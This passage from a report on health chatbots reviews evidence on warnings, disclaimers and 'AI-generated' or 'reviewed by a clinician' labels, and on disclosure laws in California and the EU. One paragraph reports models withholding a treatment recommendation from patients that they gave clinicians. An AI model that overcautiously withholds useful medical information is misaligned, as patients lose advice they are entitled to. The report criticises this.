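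Studies of how people use AI answers also give little support to general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on whether people doubt, check and rely on these answers. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not. Patients know less medicine than these students, so they would find it harder to use such a warning to make a better decision.

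People may also accept a fault they know about. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants were told that AI tends to distort people's writing, for example by making their political opinions seem more extreme. They edited the AI's paragraphs no more often than participants who weren't warned, 23.1% of whom made edits. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight may know the answer could be wrong but accept it because they want one now.

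Disclaimers may give a company some legal protection even if they do not change behaviour, but Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

### Telling wrong advice from right

A warning helps most if people reject wrong advice and still follow right advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot conversations, three each about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The researchers considered ten of the answers right and five wrong.

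| Wrong answer about | Thought it was accurate | Thought it was inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 76.5% |

The remaining participants were neutral. On average, 23% accepted a wrong answer, 75% accepted a right one and 14% thought a right one was inaccurate. So people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, which is more than participants in the MIT study managed. The most widely believed wrong answer began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." The researchers had classed it as tentative, but participants tended to find the chatbot confident regardless of its wording.

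Seven of the 15 answers carried a disclaimer. After reading those, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, depending on the scenario. The range was 41% to about 88% for the eight answers without a disclaimer. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so they show no sign that disclaimers consistently made people more careful.

The study's design cannot show whether the disclaimers had any effect. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were right, while four of the five wrong answers had none. If people were keener to get a second opinion on an answer without a disclaimer, that may be because they noticed it was wrong. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone read the scenarios in the same order, so people may have become more critical or more tired as they went on. No clinician checked which answers were right. Participants reported only what they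 would do. A second opinion is also not always the better choice. One of the right answers told a person with chest pain to call emergency services immediately, and someone who consulted another source first could lose time.

A disclaimer that appears with every answer cannot help patients judge which answers to trust. But if 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers were wrong, and a warning appeared on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it would mark 12 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Of the marked answers, 43% would be wrong, compared with 11% of the unmarked ones (8 of 72). That difference would be useful to a patient, although some people might take the absence of a warning as approval and follow the eight wrong answers that had none.

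Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one form of selective warning and an ordinary disclaimer. They asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. They could earn a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong about as often as it was right.

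One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. A third saw coloured highlighting on the words the model had given a low probability. A fourth read an argument that supported the answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

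| Logic questions | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. It was simpler than the other methods and took little extra time to read. No method improved the balance on the jar task. The researchers made a dozen such comparisons across the two tasks, so the single positive result (p = 0.04) could easily be due to chance.

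The conditions were also more favourable than a patient's would be. Participants had already thought about each question, had money at stake and saw the disclaimer at most four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same message constantly learn to ignore it. None of the tasks was medical, and a logic question, unlike most questions about medicines, contains everything needed to check the advice.

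A warning may work better if it describes a specific fault. Blanchard and colleagues report an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that people who learned that a chatbot intended to persuade them were less persuaded. A warning on a health chatbot might state that it does not know which medicines the patient takes, a fact the patient can act on.

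### Having something better to turn to

In the earlier worked example, whether a blanket warning helped depended on how well the user decided without the chatbot. Many of Zhou's participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers on health campaigns, which found that frightening messages worked better when they also explained what to do about the danger.

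The cards made people less comfortable using a chatbot, relative to an ordinary search engine, for medical questions and for help with living with a condition or impairment. This shift may be reasonable, because people in the Oxford trial who used their usual sources did no worse than those who used a chatbot. But search results range from government sites to social media, and a person who switches from a chatbot to an anonymous forum gains little.

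Participants were more comfortable with a chatbot than with a search engine for emotional companionship, whether or not they had read the cards about the risks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people seeking companionship value a chatbot's immediate, non-judgemental replies more than its accuracy. The comparison is weak, though, because a list of web pages offers little companionship. A friend or a helpline would have been a fairer alternative, but the study did not ask about either.

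For patients without a regular doctor, a warning has to come with an alternative they can use, such as the number of a free nurse line. Denecke and Gabarron similarly recommend that chatbots tie warnings to the symptom and include an instruction, such as calling emergency services for chest pain.

### Whether warnings frighten people off useful advice

A bare disclaimer seems too weak to do much good, or to do much harm by making people reject good advice. In the Bo experiment, the disclaimer did not significantly reduce how often people followed correct advice, on either the logic questions or the jars. In the Spearing experiment, ChatGPT's disclaimer had no measurable effect.

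Stronger measures carry a greater risk that people will reject right advice. Highlighting the uncertain words reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed on the logic questions from 56% to 38%, but they also seemed to reject more right advice (48% against 34%, though this increase was not significant). The effect on patients would depend on how often the chatbot is right, which in the experiment was about half the time. If it were right in 90% of the cases where it disagreed with the user, and people behaved as they did on the logic questions, they would choose correctly between its advice and their own answer 64% of the time with plain advice (0.9 × 66% + 0.1 × 44%) and 53% of the time with highlighting (0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 62%). People would probably behave differently with a more accurate chatbot, but the result is in the same direction as the earlier example of the blanket warning.

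Zhou's cards also had a drawback. They made people more reluctant to ask a chatbot medical questions, including what a test result or medical term means, and explaining these is probably among the things chatbots do best. Comfort with asking about diet and exercise did not change significantly. The Sydney lesson was more selective and put people off only the higher-risk questions.

Patients can also miss useful advice because the chatbot itself is cautious. Flathers and colleagues asked models for recommendations about a person with binge-eating disorder, for which the FDA has approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. When the request was general, the models recommended the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the share rose to 79%. A patient who did not know that a drug existed would be unlikely to ask.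 A suggestion to ask a doctor about all the treatment options might help, but another disclaimer would not.

How much harm a warning does by leading patients to ignore a chatbot depends on the question. Someone with chest pain loses very little by ignoring the chatbot and calling an ambulance. But a patient with a confusing scan report and no appointment for a month may lose the only explanation available. A warning about which parts of the answer to check with the doctor would help that patient more.

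## Telling patients that AI is involved and who checked it

A patient may read "AI wrote this" or "a clinician reviewed this" beside a reply. These messages describe where the reply came from. A warning about how it might be wrong gives different information, and both can apply to the same reply.

A patient who reads "AI wrote this" can infer that software composed the text, so a confident tone is no sign that anybody knows her case. She still can't tell how often the software is wrong, which of her records it used, or whether anyone read the reply before she did. If the label says "a clinician reviewed this", she can infer that a licensed person had a chance to correct the text and shares responsibility for it, but not how long the clinician spent or whether the clinician looked at anything except the draft.

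Suppose a woman who takes methotrexate for arthritis asks about a bladder infection through her clinic's portal, and the AI drafts a reply recommending the antibiotic trimethoprim. That advice is sensible for most people, but taking trimethoprim with methotrexate can dangerously suppress her bone marrow. A doctor who checks her medication list will stop the message, but one who reads only the draft may well send it and could truthfully add "reviewed by a clinician".

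### What clinics and companies have to say

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI (software that composes new text, images or sound) to communicate with patients about their health. Each communication must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice goes at the top of a letter or email and stays visible throughout a chat or video. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and end. Messages about appointments and bills need no notice.

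The law does not cover companies that offer chatbots directly to the public, because these companies are not clinics. It also exempts any message that a licensed clinician has "read and reviewed". Legislators amended the bill to add this exemption, according to the Medical Board of California (2024).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits developers and the organisations that use their products from implying, through titles or phrases, that a licensed person is providing the AI's advice. The ban covers advertising and the product's replies. Each use of such a title or phrase counts as a separate violation, and licensing boards can go to court to stop violations. The "physician assistant bot" in the Toronto study would be a risky name in California, because physician assistants need a licence.

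AB 489 bans misleading titles, but it doesn't require a company to say who, if anyone, checks the advice. A chatbot that claims no title can still write "I've looked at your results and I'm not worried". An analysis of the bill prepared for the California Legislature quotes Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who doubts that telling users they are talking to AI is enough to prevent harm.

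Utah's House Bill 452, enacted in 2025, requires companies that offer mental health chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI and not a human before someone first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. California's SB 903, a 2026 bill on AI in psychotherapy, would have allowed some professional uses of AI with the client's consent, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), but the governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

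Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the company that provides a chatbot to design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time of their first interaction, unless this is obvious. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

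The dates are easy to confuse because the EU postponed other parts of the Act in July. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes one short grace period in that article, which gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Patients do not see these marks, which help software detect AI text.

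Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a company must make clear to users that its chatbot is not human, but it need not explain whether a clinician checks the answers. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but chatbots that give health advice will probably need to repeat it, and a chatbot has to disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

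According to the guidelines, this notice should help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. That seems optimistic for public chatbots, since nearly everyone in the experiment on public policy chats knew without a label that they were talking to AI. People can learn more from the notice in a patient portal, where staff and software answer in the same window.

| Who answers a question about the patient's health | California, AB 3030 | EU, Article 50 |
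|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Law does not apply | AI notice, unless obvious |
| Clinic's AI agent, with no clinician reading first | AI notice and a way to reach a human | AI notice |
| Clinician who reads an AI draft and sends it | No notice | No notice, if the review was a proper one |
| Scripted agent | No notice | No notice, if the software is too simple to count as AI |
| Doctor who consults AI, then writes the reply herself | No notice | No notice |

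In the EU, a company can't skip telling patients that AI is involved just because a human could step in. An assistant like Alan's, which sends messages immediately while a doctor watches, therefore still needs a notice.

### Why the exemption hides the difference

AB 3030 requires a notice on AI messages sent without review, but not on those a clinician has approved. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 messages about patients' health. Its AI agent sends 200 without review, doctors approve 500 AI drafts, and doctors write the other 300. Only the 200 unreviewed messages carry a notice. Patients who assume that doctors wrote every message without a notice will be wrong about 500 of the other 800.

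In a California clinic that complies with the law, "generated by AI" on a message about a patient's health means, in practice, that no licensed clinician has read it. Few patients will know this, and the required wording doesn't explain it. Clinics could fix this by adding "no clinician has read this reply", and the law does not prevent them from doing so. Patients who do work out what the notice means could still wrongly assume that a clinician has read a public chatbot's replies because the notice is missing.

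There are good reasons for the exemption. It encourages clinics to have someone read the drafts, and a clinician who approves a draft is already responsible for it. If every message carried a notice, patients might stop paying attention to it, and it could discourage them from following advice that a doctor had checked.

The main weakness of AB 3030's exemption is that the law does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and does not require the clinician to open the patient's record. For labelling AI-written articles on matters of public interest, the European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and excludes spell-checking. California could adopt a similar definition for messages to patients. The exemption also removes the duty to include instructions for reaching a human, and those instructions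 would be useful whoever wrote the message.

Carolyn Metnick, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, notes the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics not to let review become a rubber stamp. In *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) make a similar argument about the phrase "human in the loop". They think review reduces risk only if the clinician has the knowledge, time, tools and incentive to catch what the patient cannot. They also want health systems to set policies on whether and how to disclose AI, especially where oversight is not guaranteed.

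A new law may lead to patients seeing fewer notices even if AI writes as many messages as before. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* reports that the governor has signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Clinics will have to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs their care, and must not let AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence. If regulators enforce this strictly, clinics will need clinicians to approve more of what AI writes, and more messages will qualify for the exemption from AB 3030's notice requirement.

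These rules do not cover doctors who use AI behind the scenes. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that the state's Medical Practice Act lets physicians use AI as a tool without telling patients. Article 50 has a similar gap, because a patient who talks only to a doctor is not interacting with the AI. The EU will separately require organisations to inform people when using certain high-risk systems in decisions about them, but it has postponed this requirement to December 2027.

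### How labels affect trust

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies in which a total of 2,280 participants read about patients asking for medical advice. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers attributed it to a physician, to AI, or to both. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to AI, with or without a physician, and were less willing to follow it.

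Patients may also rate a doctor lower for using AI, even for paperwork. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,276 American adults. Participants rated a fictional physician described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or described with no mention of AI. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points without any mention of AI, 3.32 with administrative use and 3.16 with diagnostic use. The differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. If patients react this way in practice, a clinic that tells patients its scheduling software uses AI could lose some of them for a reason that has little to do with safety.

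A Duke University study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, found a smaller penalty for disclosing AI's role. People slightly preferred the AI's drafts to those written by clinicians. Knowing that AI had written a reply made them a little less satisfied with it, though most were satisfied either way. The study measured opinions of the messages and did not test whether anyone acted on them.

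*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz, 2026) reports two experiments, the first of which tested disclosure. In December 2023, 650 Americans imagined that they had just had a dental implant and watched a video on how to care for it. The speaker was a real woman, a realistic AI avatar or a stylised one, and some of those who saw an avatar were told beforehand that the video was AI-generated. All the videos used the same script. Participants then rated how likely they were to follow the instructions and return to the dentist.

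| Speaker in the video | Would follow the instructions (1–7) | Would return to the dentist (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Realistic avatar, AI not disclosed | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Realistic avatar, AI disclosed | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Stylised avatar, AI not disclosed | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Stylised avatar, AI disclosed | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Benadof and colleagues conclude that disclosing the use of AI did not change people's intention to follow the instructions but made them less likely to return to the dentist. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it compares the disclosed avatars with the real person, which mixes the effect of the notice with the effect of the avatar. One avatar scored slightly lower with the notice than without it, and the other scored slightly higher. With about 130 people per group, both differences could easily be due to chance. Understanding was high in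 all five groups, at about 4.6 correct answers out of 5.

Almost everyone said they would follow the instructions, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit from any label. The notice did not change people's intention to follow the instructions, which is good news for dentists. But the instructions were correct in every video, so the experiment cannot show whether the notice would have made people more careful with a wrong one. The second experiment, with 256 people, varied the avatar's gender and did not test disclosure.

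Patients may judge health advice more by whether it seems intuitive than by a label saying who gave it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment published in June 2026, attributed advice to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the nurse more credible than either AI, but the difference was modest compared with the effect of how intuitive the advice seemed. They found intuitive advice more credible from all three sources, particularly when the risk was high. A label may therefore do little to protect a patient from a wrong answer that confirms what she already believes, or to persuade her of a correct answer that surprises her, such as advice to go to hospital for a mild-looking symptom.

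Most of these participants judged imaginary situations. The real patients in the Alan trial knew which messages came from the AI and still trusted the information about as much as patients who dealt only with physicians, though few conversations were rated. A doctor who follows up, as Alan's did, may reassure patients more than a label that mentions a physician.

### Whether "reviewed by a clinician" improves reliance

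A label saying that a clinician reviewed the advice would help patients rely on it appropriately if the label raised their trust only as much as the review improved the advice. The available evidence shows that these labels change trust, but not whether the change matches the improvement.

Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe in March 2024 about documents that describe clinical trials. About 43% said they would have "a lot" or "some" trust in a document written by AI without human review, compared with 75% for AI with human review and 86% for humans alone. Telling patients that a human reviewed AI text therefore appears to raise their trust in it, but they still trust it less than text written by humans alone, which matches the result from Reis and colleagues. The survey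 did not describe who the reviewer was or what the review involved, and the documents were hypothetical.

The same label can do good or harm depending on how well clinicians review the messages, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI writes 1,000 messages, 30 of which contain a serious error. Patients follow 60% of messages with no label and 80% of those marked "reviewed by a clinician". They can't tell which messages are wrong, and reviewers correct every error they notice.

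| Invented figures, per 1,000 messages | Wrong messages sent | Wrong messages followed | Right messages followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, no label | 30 | 18 | 582 |
| Careful review that catches 70% of errors, with label | 9 | 7 | 793 |
| Careless review that catches 28% of errors, with label | 22 | 17 | 783 |

Careful review leads patients to follow more good advice and less bad advice. If the review is careless, they still follow about 200 more correct messages than they would with no review, but they act on almost as many wrong ones because the label makes them more likely to trust the errors the reviewer missed.

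If patients follow a share f₀ of messages without the label and f₁ with it, and reviewers catch a share c of errors, patients follow more wrong messages than before whenever

c < 1 − f₀ / f₁.

With these figures, the threshold is 1 − 0.6 / 0.8, or 25%. A more persuasive label requires better review. If the label doubled the share of messages that patients follow, reviewers would need to catch at least half of the errors to keep patients from following more wrong messages than before.

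Patients who learn that AI drafted a message may also make the opposite mistake and discount it, even though a doctor has checked every line. If the woman on methotrexate gets a corrected reply telling her to avoid trimethoprim but dismisses it because AI drafted it, the review has not helped her.

None of these label experiments gave people both right and wrong advice and then recorded what they did. Reis and colleagues, the dental researchers and the survey of views on physicians all measured ratings or intentions. Two other experiments examined in more detail how clinicians and AI work together. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* presented advice from an app alone, and from the app together with a dermatologist, to members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel. Some of the advice warned of high risk and some was reassuring. *Effects of Type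 and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* varied whether the AI did nothing for a physician, supplied only images and analyses, or suggested a preliminary diagnosis.

Both experiments measured trust and intentions. The dermatology experiment used only one form of supervision, and the other varied the AI's role but not how thoroughly the physician checked. So there is no evidence on whether patients distinguish "a doctor read this before we sent it" from "a doctor checks one conversation in ten", or whether they act differently depending on which they read.

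The wider research on AI-written messages has the same gap. Mishuris and colleagues discuss a systematic review of ten studies in which raters found AI's replies more empathetic than physicians'. The review found no randomised trials, no long-term data and no study that measured trust directly. In one of the studies, patients gave high ratings to some AI answers that reviewers judged potentially harmful. Mishuris and colleagues suggest that health systems track what patients do after receiving AI-drafted guidance, including how often they ask follow-up questions, seek confirmation or go for care. Clinics that already send such messages could collect much of this from their own records.

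### What patients want to be told

For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026), Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one American network. In a survey before the interviews, participants agreed strongly that all patients should know how AI is used in their care (an average of 4.48 out of 5). They were lukewarm about a right to opt out (3.33) and firmly against letting AI alone decide on treatment (1.38).

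Participants wanted to hear about AI before they were ill or under stress, in plain language supported by written or visual material. They expected their clinician to explain what the AI does and to make the final decision on treatment. They did not want a long explanation of every piece of software. For routine uses, one participant said that "one disclosure is fine per setting".

Stein and colleagues turned these answers into three levels of communication. For low-risk tools, a written notice is enough. For tools of intermediate risk, such as software that records a consultation and drafts the notes, the clinic should ask the patient to agree. For high-risk tools, the clinic should discuss risks, benefits and alternatives, and obtain informed consent. They classed software as high-risk if it acts alone or if clinicians are so likely to accept its output that their supervision is only nominal.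 Under AB 3030, by contrast, even a clinician's careless reading of the output removes the requirement for a notice.

These participants are not typical patients. Of the 21 who completed the survey, 20 were white and non-Hispanic, 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had volunteered to advise a hospital. The researchers used a language model to sort the interviews into themes and reviewed its work. When three researchers independently coded a sample, they agreed with one another only moderately better than chance, and about as well as they agreed with the model. The broad findings about what participants want are probably reliable, but the exact ranking of themes is less so.

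Larger surveys also found that people want to be told when AI is used. In the survey by Edwards and colleagues, 93% of respondents thought it at least somewhat important for drug companies and universities to disclose AI use in documents for patients, and 62% thought it very important (71% in the United States and 50% in the EU countries surveyed).

Some patients want more than a notice that AI is involved. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, participants gave feedback on sample labels for medical AI, modeled loosely on food labels. Many said that accuracy figures made them trust a tool more, and some wanted to know what a false alarm or a missed case would mean for them. Participants also looked for safeguards, such as a human who could catch mistakes. One would probably not trust a tool that was less than 75% accurate, but a tool with high overall accuracy could still miss emergencies.

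The laws meet only part of these wishes. AB 3030 and Article 50 require a notice at the time of the message or conversation, and a line of text is enough. The interviewees wanted a clinician to explain well before then. AB 3030 does better on access to a person, since unreviewed messages must include instructions for reaching one. Neither law requires a clinic to name the reviewer, describe the review or give an error rate.

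The gap is widest for messages that a clinician has approved. The interviewees wanted to know about AI in their care even when a clinician makes the final decision, but California lets clinics leave it out in that case. A clinic could still tell patients, for example with "AI drafted this reply, and Dr Shah checked it against your medication list before sending it". The experiments suggest that patients may trust the clinic slightly less if it mentions AI. But they would learn what the doctor checked, and the woman on methotrexate would have a reason to ask about her medicines if the reply had not mentioned them.
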